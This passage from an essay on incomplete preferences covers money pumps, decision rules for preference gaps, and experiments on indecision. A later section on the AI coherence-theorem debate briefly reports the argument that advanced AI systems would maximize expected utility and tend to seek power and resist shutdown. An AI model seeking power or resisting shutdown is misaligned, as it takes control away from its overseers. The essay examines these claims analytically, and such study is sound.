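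Closing the gaps with a simple tie-breaker would be riskier than keeping them and using the stay-put rule. Gustafsson also describes a coffee drinker who prefers less sugar whenever he can't taste the difference. He prefers one lump to two and two to three, but three to one. These preferences form a cycle, so the classic money pump works on him. The program would have the same problem if it chose the cheaper option whenever two ranges overlapped, and Low were the cheapest option and High the most expensive.

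### Why separate errors can't explain the apple and the orange

The program can't reproduce every kind of gap. In the usual example, with the apple A, the orange B and their soured versions A− and B−, there is a gap between A− and B and another between B− and A.

If a program estimates all four options separately and prefers A to A− and B to B−, then A's whole range lies above A−'s, and B's whole range lies above B−'s. If A−'s range ends no higher than B−'s, then B's range also lies above A−'s, so the program prefers B to A−. Otherwise, A's range also lies above B−'s, so the program prefers A to B−. Either way, at least one of the two gaps is missing, even if the margins of error differ.

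Gustafsson assumes such gaps are symmetrical. He argues that if you can sour one option without closing the gap, you should be able to sour the other, because whatever makes the options hard to compare should work in both directions. His money pump against gaps depends on this assumption, which is false of the program. If we sour Middle from 11.5 to 9.4, with an error of ±1, the program prefers the original to the soured version but still can't rank the soured version against Low. But any souring of Low that the program can detect takes it below 8, and the program then prefers Middle.

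A better program would treat the apple in A and A− as the same apple. Suppose the apple and the orange are each worth between 9 and 11, and a dollar is worth 1. Whatever the apple is worth, A is worth 1 more than A−. If the program prefers X to Y exactly when X is better for every possible combination of values, it prefers A to A− and B to B−. But A− could be worth more or less than B, and B− more or less than A, so both gaps are present. One evaluator can therefore produce the whole pattern if it keeps track of which errors the options share.

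### Missing information

Missing information doesn't have to cause a gap. Someone who knows nothing about a coin can still assign heads a probability of 1/2 and value a ticket that pays $10 on heads at $5. A gap appears only if she declines to settle on one probability.

The economist Truman Bewley built a theory of agents like this. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarize it as follows. The agent has one utility function u and a set Π of probability distributions, and

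$$p \succeq q \quad\text{exactly when}\quad E_\pi[u(p)] \ge E_\pi[u(q)]\ \text{ for every } \pi\in\Pi,$$

where E_π is the expected value under the distribution π. If Π contains only one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility theory. The theorems about lotteries that we discussed earlier use many utility functions and known probabilities, whereas Bewley uses one utility function and many probabilities.

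Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, and the agent values money at face value and puts the chance of rain somewhere between 40% and 60%. The ticket is then worth between $4 and $6 to her. She prefers it to any sure amount up to $4, prefers any sure amount from $6 upwards to the ticket, and has a gap between the ticket and any sure amount in between. If we take 50 cents off either the ticket or a sure $5, the gap between them remains, so these gaps are symmetrical in Gustafsson's sense.

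Bewley also needs a rule for choosing at a gap. According to *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025), the agent in his original model keeps the status quo, which is the stay-put rule. Someone who holds the ticket won't sell it for $5, and someone who holds $5 won't buy the ticket. The pizza customer treats pepperoni and mushroom the same way.

Each probability in Π, together with u, gives a complete ranking, so we can call the set of probabilities a committee, but its members all want money and disagree only about the chance of rain. If a better forecast narrows that chance to between 55% and 60%, the ticket is worth at least $5.50, and the agent prefers it to $5. We can then say that the member who put the chance at 40% was mistaken, though it would make no sense to say that about the member who favours pepperoni.

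A set of utility functions can also represent someone's lack of confidence in her own tastes, rather than competing wants. *Constructive Decision Theory* suggests this reading, adding that she may not have had time to think her tastes through. It cites David Schmeidler's similar observation that a set of probabilities can measure how little confidence someone has in her judgements of likelihood. On this reading, Wentworth's two pizza members could be two guesses about what one customer likes.

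### When time runs out

*Constructive Decision Theory* also lists lack of time and the need for too much computation among the reasons someone might leave a comparison unresolved. For example, if the program estimates values by averaging random simulations, its error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

Suppose the program's estimate of each option has an error of ±1 after 100 simulations. Separating Low from Middle, which differ by 1.5, requires an error below 0.75, or about 180 simulations of each. If they differed by 0.15, the program would need about 18,000, a hundred times as much computation to avoid a mistake a tenth as large. At some point it is better to stop, even if some pairs remain unranked.

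Gustafsson answers the objection that completeness is too demanding for limited minds. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if you were to compare them. You don't need to store a ranking of every pair, just as a calculator with an algorithm for addition doesn't need to store the sum of every pair of numbers.

This deals with the storage problem but not the time problem. A calculator finishes its sum, but someone comparing two careers may have to stop before she reaches a ranking. Even so, limited time doesn't make gaps unavoidable. When time runs out, the program could always report the option with the higher estimate, which gives a complete and transitive ranking as long as it keeps one estimate for each option. It has gaps only because it doesn't rank options when the evidence is weak.

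An agent with limited time can also have complete preferences, because some complete rankings are quick to compute. For example, an agent could ask a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about two options and prefer the one that gets a yes at the first question on which they differ. Ten questions are enough to sort options into 1,024 ranks, without gaps or cycles. Michael Mandler, who denies that rationality requires completeness, nevertheless called one of his papers *Rational agents are the quickest*. Whether completeness is worth having depends on how well the quick ranking matches what the agent would conclude after more thought.

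A time limit can make preferences intransitive as well as incomplete. Suppose a program compares two laptops feature by feature, taking one second for each feature on which they differ. If it hasn't finished after three seconds, it stops and reports no preference. Laptops A and B differ in screen and battery, and the program finds A better. Laptops B and C differ in keyboard and weight, and it finds B better. But A and C differ in all four features, so the program runs out of time and reports no preference between them.

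It now prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't rank A and C. Its preferences aren't transitive, so they don't form a preorder, and no unanimous committee can represent them. Some agents with limited time are therefore counterexamples to the claim that a committee can at least describe any agent with incomplete preferences.

The program's preferences contain no cycle, so they still meet Bradley's weaker condition. How much the missing comparison matters depends on the rule for gaps. Under the stay-put rule, a program that holds C refuses a direct swap for A, but will trade to B and then to A if someone offers B first. Under the permissive rule, a program that holds A may swap it for C, even though its two judgements imply that A is better. It could avoid this by storing its earlier answers and working out their consequences, but that takes time too.

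Limits on reasoning can also make someone's choices depend on how a problem is worded. *Constructive Decision Theory* discusses an experiment by McNeil and colleagues on treatments for lung cancer, in which 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery when told how many patients survive, but 44% did when the same results were given as how many die. The paper's theory allows for a decision maker who hasn't noticed that "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are equivalent, so one evaluator who misses an inference can look like two evaluators who disagree.

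### Experiments that pay people to report their indecision

A single choice can't distinguish indifference from indecision, but Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that a person's wider pattern of choices may reveal the difference. Several experiments have tried to separate the two directly.

Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 people online to compare gambles whose payoff depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. Each person compared 25 gambles with each of two reference gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti used the answers to estimate each person's preferences and predict her choice in a question she never saw, and based a possible bonus on that predicted choice. They left the "don't know" answers out of the estimate,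 so someone who was unsure had a reason to say so.

About 39% of participants gave that answer at least once, but it made up only 2% to 3% of all comparisons, against about 4.5% for indifference. Those who gave it did so an average of 3.3 times out of 50. Participants also took longest over the pairs they couldn't rank. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share who reported indecision at least once rose to 76%, as you would expect if some gaps arise because the comparison is difficult.

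Uncertainty about the word of the day explained little of this. Among participants who were unsure of their probability estimate, 43% reported indecision, compared with 36% of those who were sure. The overall share reporting indecision was the same when the experimenters told people the exact probability. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure of their own attitude to risk. Imprecise tastes therefore seem to matter more in this setting than Bewley's imprecise probabilities.

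The participants also answered the same questions without the options of indifference and indecision, and 95% of them reversed at least one strict preference they had stated in the other version. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as signs of hidden gaps. Reversals were more common on the questions that other people said they couldn't answer, which gives some support to that reading. But with 50 questions to repeat, a careless answer or two could also produce a reversal, so the 95% is much weaker evidence than the 39%.

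Halevy and colleagues object that this payment scheme doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. Participants also couldn't teach the algorithm that they would rather randomize than pick either gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti concede that, in theory, their scheme doesn't make honesty the best strategy for every belief and preference, but argue that people answered truthfully in practice.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used choices that paid out directly. Two urns each held 100 red and black balls, one in a known mixture and the other in an unknown mixture. Participants won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour was drawn. They made 21 choices between the urns, as the known mixture went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. They could also choose a middle option, labelled as indifference, which left the choice to a fair random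 device.

Someone who assigns the unknown urn a single probability of winning should take the middle option at most once, when the known urn offers exactly that probability. About half of the participants took it several times. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, hardly anyone took the middle option more than once. Mistakes or a general failure to notice small differences are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

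But some people might just like to randomize when the odds are unknown, because a coin flip between betting on red and betting on black wins half the time whatever is in the urn. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore added a second task. According to Halevy and colleagues, this task measured how much people would pay to randomize, and a refusal to pay anything counted as a sign of incompleteness. Cettolin and Riedl found that about half of the participants behaved as a variant of Bewley's theory predicts. They also rule out intransitive indifference, of the kind Luce described, as the explanation.

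Halevy and colleagues addressed the same problem with bets on which of two shapes is larger. Their 218 participants could bet on either shape or randomize between the bets. For each bet, participants also stated what known chance of winning they would consider equally good, and they could give a range instead of a single figure. Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets and then randomizes evenly between them. Halevy and colleagues prove that even a very broad class of complete preferences, which allows for hedging, can't explain this combination.

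Participants randomized between the bets in 63% of rounds. Plain indifference could explain 32% of these rounds, and hedging another 38%. No model in the broad class could explain the remaining 30%. Halevy and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on how often preferences were incomplete, because someone with incomplete preferences might behave in a way that complete preferences could also explain.

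They also compared a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles that had almost exactly the same areas:

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| Gave exactly 50% for both bets | 50% | 18% |
| Gave a range for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |
| Behaviour that hedging can't explain | 19% | 28% |
| Median response time | 39 seconds | 48 seconds |

People identified the larger shape about equally well in both pairs, but they were more likely to treat the squares as a tie and to be undecided about the rectangles. You can compare squares by one side alone, while rectangles can differ in both width and height.

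This is good evidence that people can have gaps without competing wants. Every participant wanted the same prize, and each pair of shapes had a correct answer. You could still describe someone's indecision as a disagreement between a subagent who looks at width and one who looks at height, but they would have different evidence about area, not different interests. The experiment doesn't show that all human gaps work like this, because it didn't test choices that may have no correct answer, such as the choice between two careers.

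People who say they are undecided may sometimes be indifferent, so what looks like a gap in their preferences may only be a tie. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment on choices without risk, in which people could select several options from each menu. Models of stable preferences, with or without ties and gaps, explained the decisions of nearly 60% of participants well. Those preferences typically included real indifference.

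### How to tell the mechanisms apart

We can learn more about what causes an agent's gaps by changing its circumstances:

| Change | One evaluator with separate errors | Missing evidence about the world | Lasting conflict between wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing time, same evidence | Gaps shrink | Gaps may remain | Gaps remain |
| New evidence about the options | Gaps shrink if the estimates improve | Gaps usually shrink | Gaps remain once the facts are clear |
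| An improvement to either option that the agent notices | At least one of the two improvements settles the choice | Neither may settle it | Neither may settle it |

The simplest test is to give the program more computing time. If it ranks more pairs the longer it runs, its gaps probably come from the limits of its evaluator. If a gap remains even with a thousand times as much computing time, the result is less conclusive. The gap may reflect a conflict between wants, but the difference in value could also be too small to detect, or the evidence may not be enough to settle the question.

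Some evidence suggests that thinking helps people too. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), participants who had to choose from every menu seem to have become more consistent during the experiment, although they received no new information. The paper interprets this as participants learning their own preferences by introspection. The change fits an evaluator who needs time, but subagents who gradually reach a compromise could also produce it.

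Another clue is whether people will pay to postpone a decision. Cailloux and Destercke mention Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposal to treat willingness to pay a small price for this as a sign that someone can't compare the options. In Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, people did pay to postpone choices to a later session. Waiting makes more sense for someone who expects to know more later than for a committee whose members will want the same things next week. But Cettolin and Riedl point out that interpreting these delays as evidence of incomplete preferences requires a link between such preferences and a taste for flexibility. A person with complete preferences might also pay to keep her options open.

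Response times are weaker evidence. People were slower when they reported indecision in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, and also when their choices ruled out complete preferences in the experiment with shapes. Either a slow evaluator or a long argument between subagents would explain this.

If the agent is a program, we can also inspect its code. Suppose we find two complete rankings of pizzas and a routine that rejects any swap that is a loss on either ranking. If we delete the ranking that favours pepperoni, the program should start swapping pepperoni for mushroom, because nothing blocks that swap any more. That result would be strong evidence that the subagents are part of the program's mechanism as well as our description of it. The program with one imprecise evaluator has no such ranking to delete, and removing the evaluator would leave it with no preferences.

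## An apple, an orange and two offers: a loss the agent may avoid

A trader can try to make money from gaps in an agent's preferences, whether they come from competing wants or from one hurried evaluator. The simplest attempt takes two offers. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested it in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump.

The agent starts with the apple, A. It strictly prefers A to A−, the apple minus a dollar, but it has a gap between the orange, B, and each of the other two. The trader announces both offers in advance:

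| Node | Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap A for B | Go to node 2 | A |
| 2 | Swap B for A− | A− | B |

At node 2 the agent prefers neither B nor A−, so under the permissive rule it may take either. At node 1 it therefore can't use backward induction to predict which it will take. It knows only that accepting the first offer will lead to B or A−, and B is no worse than A. So it seems free to accept the first offer too. But if it accepts both, it ends up with A−, its original apple less a dollar, when it could have kept A by refusing the first.

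This couldn't happen if the agent were indifferent between the apple and the orange, because it would then prefer the orange to A− and refuse the second swap. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, uses this difference to distinguish indifference from preferential gaps. An agent can make any number of trades between options it is indifferent between without ending up worse off, but trades across gaps can leave it with a worse outcome.

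An example by Wlodek Rabinowicz, which Gustafsson discusses, shows how two acceptable swaps can add up to a loss. Suppose the agent is undecided between two complete rankings. From best to worst, one is B, A, A− and the other is A, A−, B. Swapping A for B is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is an improvement on the second. But the two swaps together take the agent from A to A−, which is worse on both. If we treat the rankings as committee members, the stay-put rule requires every member's consent to a swap, while the permissive rule allows a swap if at least one member gains. The agent can therefore lose its dollar under the permissive rule, because one member approves the first swap and the other approves the second.

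### Why the trader can't count on the dollar

The pump is non-forcing, since the agent may refuse either offer. If the agent accepts the orange and then refuses the second offer, the trader has exchanged an orange for an apple and made no money. Gustafsson points out that this exchange may not be in the trader's interest and is not against the interest of the agent.

Suppose the trader approaches 100 such agents, and each tosses a fair coin whenever it faces a gap. On average, 50 keep the apple, 25 stop at the orange and 25 pay the dollar. The trader collects $25 and ends up with 25 apples in place of 25 oranges. He makes a profit if he sells both fruits at the same price, but he loses overall if an orange is worth over a dollar more to him than an apple. So the scheme can be profitable on average, even though he can't rely on any particular agent to pay.

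The losses can also add up for a single agent. If the trader made a similar pair of offers 100 times, always starting with whichever fruit the agent lacked, and its preference gaps remained despite the payments, the coin-tossing agent would lose about $25. Its preferences never require it to lose anything. It loses money because it tosses a coin at each gap without considering what it has already given up.

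### A rule that takes past refusals into account

Defenders of incomplete preferences answer the pump with the history rule, which forbids the agent from choosing anything strictly worse than an option it turned down earlier. Trading something away counts as turning it down, so an agent that has swapped its apple for the orange must refuse A−, which is worse than the apple it gave up. Keeping the orange doesn't go against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A− to the orange.

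The three rules lead to different results:

| Rule | What the agent may end up with |
|---|---|
| Stay-put rule | A |
| Permissive rule | A, B or A− |
| History rule | A or B |

The history rule lets the agent take the orange, which the stay-put rule forbids. It also prevents longer pumps. To pump an agent, a trader has to leave it with something strictly worse than what it could have kept. The agent must have turned down the better option earlier, so the rule forbids it to accept the worse one.

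This protection would be worth less if the rule sometimes made the agent choose something it liked less. Its defenders argue that this never happens if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can reason by backward induction. Suppose it can either keep X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. The agent goes on only if at least one of Y and Z is not strictly worse than X. If both were worse, it would foresee this and keep X.
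2. Suppose it goes on, and the rule then makes it act against a preference. This means that the rule forbids one option, say Y, and leaves it with Z, although it strictly prefers Y to Z.
3. The rule forbids Y only because the agent turned down X and strictly prefers X to Y.
4. By transitivity, the agent also strictly prefers X to Z.
5. So Y and Z are both worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

In a longer series of offers with finitely many outcomes and no chance events, the agent can start by picking a final outcome to which it prefers no other available outcome, then make the choices that lead there. This way, it never has to break the rule or act against a preference. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a related rule for choosing between plans.

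The argument needs transitive preferences, which the program that compares laptops and sometimes runs out of time doesn't have. It prefers laptop A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C. If it trades A for C and is then offered B, the history rule forbids it from taking B, because B is worse than the A it gave up, even though it prefers B to C. If its preferences were transitive, it would have preferred A to C and had no reason to give up A.

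The other two assumptions keep the agent out of situations where the rule forbids every option. Suppose it swaps its apple for an orange, the orange turns out to be rotten, and the trader will only exchange it for the apple minus one dollar or the apple minus two. All three options are now worse than the original apple, so the rule forbids them all. An agent that knew about the rot and could think two steps ahead would have kept its apple. If it didn't know, its loss is no evidence against its preferences, because someone with complete preferences could make the same mistake. But the defence is limited by its reliance on advance knowledge. One defender of the rule has become less confident that we can assume advanced AI systems will know their offers in advance when we predict what they will do.

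Critics also point out that the rule takes memory, which the agent might put to better use. The agent only has to store the best options it has turned down. If it has turned down both A and A−, it can forget A−, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A. In this example, it has to store at most one deal with an apple and one with an orange, but an agent with gaps between thousands of options might have to store thousands.

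The rule doesn't protect against every gamble that will probably go badly. Suppose the agent's committee has one member who values the orange at $10 more than the apple, and another who values the apple at $10 more than the orange. The agent has swapped its apple for the orange, and the trader now offers a lottery in which it keeps the orange with probability p and otherwise gets A−. Compared with the original apple, the orange-loving member values this lottery at

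$$10p-(1-p)=11p-1.$$

This is positive when p is greater than 1/11. The rule then allows the lottery because one member thinks the chance of an orange is worth the risk, even though the agent may be far more likely to lose a dollar than to keep the orange. If p is 1/11 or less, the lottery is worse than the apple for one member and no better for the other, so the rule forbids it.

### Choices that go round in a circle without doing harm

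The economist Michael Mandler has a similar defence that uses the stay-put rule. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that an agent can make intransitive choices and still be rational. We can build an example from the apple and the orange. Three people have the same preferences as our agent and follow the stay-put rule, but they start with different things:

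| Starts with | Offer | Leaves with |
|---|---|---|
| A− | B | A− |
| B | A | B |
| A− | A | A |

If we treat each choice as a preference, these people prefer A− to B, B to A, and A to A−. This cycle appears only because we have combined choices made from different starting points. To gain the dollar through the classic money pump, a trader would have to move someone from A to B and then from B to A−, but a person who holds A refuses to swap it for B.

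*The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler, 2025) applies this point to the standard axioms under two definitions of preference. Preferences can be incomplete if they are defined as the agent's judgements about its own welfare, and intransitive, as in the table, if they are defined as whatever the agent chooses. The stay-put rule protects the agent from harm in both cases.

Behavioural economists more often explain attachment to the status quo by letting preferences change with what a person owns. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), Mandler objects that this treats one person with different possessions as a set of distinct agents, which makes it impossible to judge whether her decisions leave her better or worse off. If she is one agent when she owns an apple and another when she owns an orange, we have no common standard for comparing where she started with where she finished. One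 fixed set of incomplete preferences gives us that standard, since A− is worse than A whatever she holds. Wentworth's committee also avoids the problem, because its members stay the same when the pizza changes.

### Does a theorem rule these agents out?

The two-offer pump has become part of a dispute about artificial intelligence. A common argument in AI safety starts from "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Proponents infer that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be expected-utility maximizers, because such systems won't pursue dominated strategies. Many add that these systems would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

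In 2023 a critic of this argument objected that no such theorem exists, and went through the usual candidates:

| Theorem | Conclusion | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Agents that satisfy certain axioms maximize expected utility | No mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | A bookmaker can exploit anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability | No constraint on preferences |
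| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | No mention of preferences or losses |
| Complete Class Theorem | Undominated policies maximize expected utility for some set of probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The argument seems to go back to a 2007 paper on self-improving AI by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility theory from the assumption that an agent has no vulnerabilities. According to the same critic, Omohundro overlooked completeness because he assumed that any transitive relation ranks every pair of options.

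Part of this dispute is about words. The critic doesn't count money-pump arguments as theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. But theorems also have assumptions. We could restate Gustafsson's arguments as theorems with his principles as premises, though we would still have to decide whether to believe them.

Defenders of coherence theorems have a better reply, which is to combine the Complete Class Theorem with money pumps for the axioms it assumes. The theorem is about policies, which tell an agent what to do after each possible observation. Suppose an agent must decide about an umbrella before it knows the weather, and these are its utilities:

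| Policy | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take a working umbrella | 4 | 1 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Take a broken umbrella | 0 | 1 |

The broken umbrella is dominated, since a working one is better in the rain and just as good in dry weather. It is never the best choice if there is any chance of rain. Each of the other two policies is best for some probability of rain. Taking the working umbrella is best if rain is more likely than not, and taking nothing is best if it is less likely. The theorem generalizes this result, so an agent that avoids dominated policies acts as if it were maximizing expected utility.

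To justify the missing axioms, the defenders would use the classic money pump on an agent with cyclic preferences. If the agent's preferences have gaps instead, they would offer to swap the two goods it has no preference between, in whichever direction completes a cycle. They expect the agent to accept because it prefers neither good.

The critic makes two objections. First, the money pump against cyclic preferences shows only that preferences should not be cyclic, and preferences can be acyclic without being transitive, as the laptop program's are. Second, an agent with no preference between two goods may still refuse to swap one for the other. Under the history rule, it refuses A− after giving up A.

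The defenders then ask for an example of a powerful agent that doesn't maximize expected utility and yet never does something dominated. They say that a rock wouldn't count, since it avoids dominated strategies only by having no preferences. The critic replies that a rock is the wrong comparison, because we can represent it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. His example is an arbitrarily powerful agent with the preferences from the two-offer pump. The proof of the Complete Class Theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because the proof requires a number in every cell of a table like the one above, and no single set of numbers can represent a gap.

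This answer seems right, but the defenders can recover part of their conclusion. One participant in the discussion suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences might behave as if it had picked a utility function at random at the start and then followed it. An agent using the history rule behaves this way in the two-offer pump, where it either keeps its apple, as an apple lover would, or takes the orange and stops, as an orange lover would.

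It doesn't always fit. Suppose a committee has two members and a menu of three options:

| Option | Apple lover's utility | Orange lover's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 10 | 0 |
| Orange | 0 | 10 |
| Fruit salad | 4 | 4 |

The members don't unanimously prefer either fruit to the salad, so the agent may choose the salad. But no weighted average of their utilities puts the salad first. One member always has at least half the weight, so that member's favourite fruit scores at least 5, while the salad always scores 4.

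The salad is a reasonable choice only if the agent can't toss a coin. A coin toss between the apple and the orange has an expected utility of 5 for both members, so they unanimously prefer it to the salad. If the agent can toss coins freely, the geometric argument for the Complete Class Theorem applies with committee members in place of rain and dry weather, so for finitely many members and options, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities.

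So the defenders are right about one large class of agents. If an agent has a finite committee of expected-utility maximizers, can randomize, and avoids dominated plans, an observer of a single series of its choices could mistake it for an expected-utility maximizer. But the agent's preferences don't fix how much weight each committee member gets, and it might act on different weights next time. The result also doesn't cover agents who violate independence, such as one version of Mira.

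An agent that follows the history rule always keeps the orange rather than take A− after giving up the apple. Some critics suspect that this is just a new preference under another name, and on some definitions of preference we could call it one. But an agent with the same preferences that found an orange in the street might well swap it for A−, so the "preference" would depend on how the agent got the orange. We could also define preference so that anyone who prefers the orange to A− always takes a free chance to make the orange more likely and A− less likely. The history rule doesn't require this, since it may allow several lotteries over the orange and A− without ranking them.

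Others defend completeness on practical grounds. They expect that anyone who builds the most powerful agent they can, without understanding precisely how it works, will get something close to an expected-utility maximizer. They add that an agent with one small gap in its preferences hardly differs from such a maximizer. The original critic accepts that this may well be true, but replies that an agent can have many gaps and could then behave quite differently. He mainly disputes the claim that the threat of exploitation will later drive an AI that starts out with gaps to complete its preferences. The two-offer pump gives little support to that claim, because an agent can escape it by following a suitable rule.

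An essay from May 2026 argues that even a proof of completeness wouldn't show that advanced AI must be dangerous, because a utility function can cover an agent's actions as well as their results. For example, a trading program could assign a utility of 1 to doing what a profit maximizer would do when that is legal, 1 to making no trade when it isn't, and 0 to anything else. This program would maximize utility but never break the law to make money. The essay recommends arguing directly about which kinds of agents are easiest to train and most competitive to deploy. That seems sensible, because knowing that an AI maximizes utility tells us very little about what it will do. Once utility functions can depend on actions and histories, almost any behaviour maximizes one, including that of a robot that only twitches.

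### Is the apple a sunk cost?

Gustafsson objects more directly to letting past refusals matter. When the agent chooses between the orange and A−, it can no longer keep its original apple for free. That lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and he holds that only the options still available should count, as Decision-Tree Separability requires. An agent that gave up an apple for its orange now faces the same options as one that found its orange in the street, so it is hard to see why only one of them should have to refuse A−.

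He adds that an agent that ends up with A− should regret trading the apple for the orange, not the later swap. In the later swap it gave up only the orange, which it didn't prefer to A−.

A defender can reply that the history rule differs from the usual sunk-cost mistake. Someone who sits through a terrible film because she paid for the ticket does something she would rather not do. The history rule never requires this if its three assumptions hold. The agent uses the past to choose between options when its preferences don't settle the matter, and tossing a coin would be no more rational.

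The objection is also weaker if the rule is just a policy the agent follows rather than a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, the Conservative Approach, on which you follow a plan you have adopted unless you prefer not to. He grants that this doesn't mean choosing against your preferences, and that it conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only if rationality requires the policy. By his own standards, then, an agent that always keeps the orange makes no irrational choice when it refuses A−. This is enough if we want to know whether an AI with gaps will lose money, since its designers could build the rule in.

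Even if following the rule is rationally acceptable, taking A− after giving up the apple may be rationally acceptable too. In that case, a rational agent with the same preferences could still lose the dollar, so rationality alone wouldn't protect it. To rule this out, a defender has to claim that breaking the rule would be irrational, and that claim is much harder to defend against the sunk-cost objection.

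The agent could also use the policy to justify accepting the orange. If it is certain that it will refuse A− later, the offer of the orange is in effect a choice between A and B, with no risk of losing a dollar. Gustafsson considers this reply but still thinks the agent should keep its apple, however certain it is of what it would do next. His forcing pump uses this caution to exploit the agent.

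## Four offers that force a loss

An agent that keeps its apple because it might later mishandle the orange is safe from the two-offer pump. Gustafsson turns the same caution against it in his Precaution Money Pump. The agent again starts with the apple, A, and the trader announces every offer in advance. This time, accepting any offer ends the dealing:

| Node | Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
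|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay $1 and keep the apple | A− | Go to node 2 |
| 2 | Pay $2 and keep the apple | A−− | Go to node 3 |
| 3 | Swap the apple for the orange | B | Go to node 4 |
| 4 | Swap the apple and $1 for the orange | B− | A |

The agent prefers A to A−, A− to A−−, and B to B−. It has a gap between A−− and B, and between B− and A. By transitivity, it has a gap between every apple option and every orange option. These are the preferences of the committee in which one member values the apple at $10 more than the orange and the other values the orange at $10 more than the apple.

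We can solve the tree backwards:

- Node 4: The agent has a gap between B− and A, so it may choose either.
- Node 3: It can take B now, or go on and end up with A or B−. It doesn't prefer A to B, and B− is worse than B. Going on could therefore cost it something and can't gain it anything, so it takes the orange.
- Node 2: The choice is in effect between A−− and B. The agent has a gap here too, so it may choose either.
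- Node 1: It can take A− now, or go on and end up with A−− or B. It doesn't prefer B to A−, and A−− is worse than A−. So it pays the dollar.

The agent could have kept its apple for free by refusing all four offers. It pays a dollar because it might otherwise pay two, and the trader gives it nothing in return.

A short-sighted agent would avoid this loss. It would compare A− with the apple it holds and refuse, and it would refuse A−− for the same reason. Unlike the classic money pump against cyclic preferences, this one works only on agents that look ahead.

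### Why the agent has to be cautious

At nodes 1 and 3, the solution uses a principle that Gustafsson calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. It applies when you can either take something now or go on to a choice between a soured version of it and another option. Under the principle, you should take the thing now unless you prefer the other option to the soured version. At node 3, the thing is the orange, its soured version is B−, and the other option is A. At node 1, the thing is A−, its soured version is A−−, and the other option is the orange that the agent would take at node 3.

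He derives the principle from four assumptions. Call the thing X, its soured version X−, and the other later option Y.

1. Passing up X and then choosing X− is an irrational pair of choices if you knew what you would be offered. (He calls this the Irrationality of Single Sourings.)
2. If your beliefs and preferences are in order, an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. (The Principle of Rational Decomposition.)
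3. The choice of X− over Y isn't irrational, because X is no longer available and you don't prefer Y to X−. (Decision-Tree Separability.)
4. So if you end up with X−, your mistake was to pass up X.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what you actually go on to do. So passing up X is irrational even if you later choose Y. (The Principle of Future-Choice Independence.)

The pump fails without the last step. In a 2016 paper, Gustafsson held that passing up the apple in the two-offer pump is irrational if the agent later takes A−, but permissible if it keeps the orange. On that view, an agent that refuses all four offers and keeps its apple has done nothing wrong. He now rejects the view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on the future.

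Backward induction also raises a technical worry. The argument concludes that refusing at node 1 is irrational, but it assumes that the agent would be rational at nodes 2 to 4, which the agent can reach only by refusing at node 1. An agent that has already made one irrational choice might well make another. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a pump against cyclic preferences that avoids this worry, because backward induction prescribes accepting at every node, and accepting ends the trading. In the four-offer pump, the agent may also refuse at node 2, so Gustafsson needs a longer proof.

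He assumes only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, as long as it has made no irrational choice. Suppose it could reach node 4 without making an irrational choice. It might then choose B−, so refusing the orange at node 3 was irrational. Suppose instead that it could get as far as node 3. It would take the orange there, which makes refusing at node 1 irrational. Finally, suppose it could get only to node 2. Refusing there would be irrational, so it would pay $2, when it should have paid $1 at node 1. Each supposition leads to a contradiction, so refusing the first offer is irrational. This argument depends on the precaution principle and seems to deal with the worry.

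### How much the trader can charge

The trader doesn't have to stop at a dollar. Gustafsson points out that if the gaps survive small changes in money, adding more rounds at the start can make the agent pay a large sum just to send the trader away. With the $10 committee, even four offers can be expensive:

| Node | Offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pay $18 and keep the apple |
| 2 | Pay $18.50 and keep the apple |
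| 3 | Swap the apple and $9 for the orange |
| 4 | Swap the apple and $9.50 for the orange |

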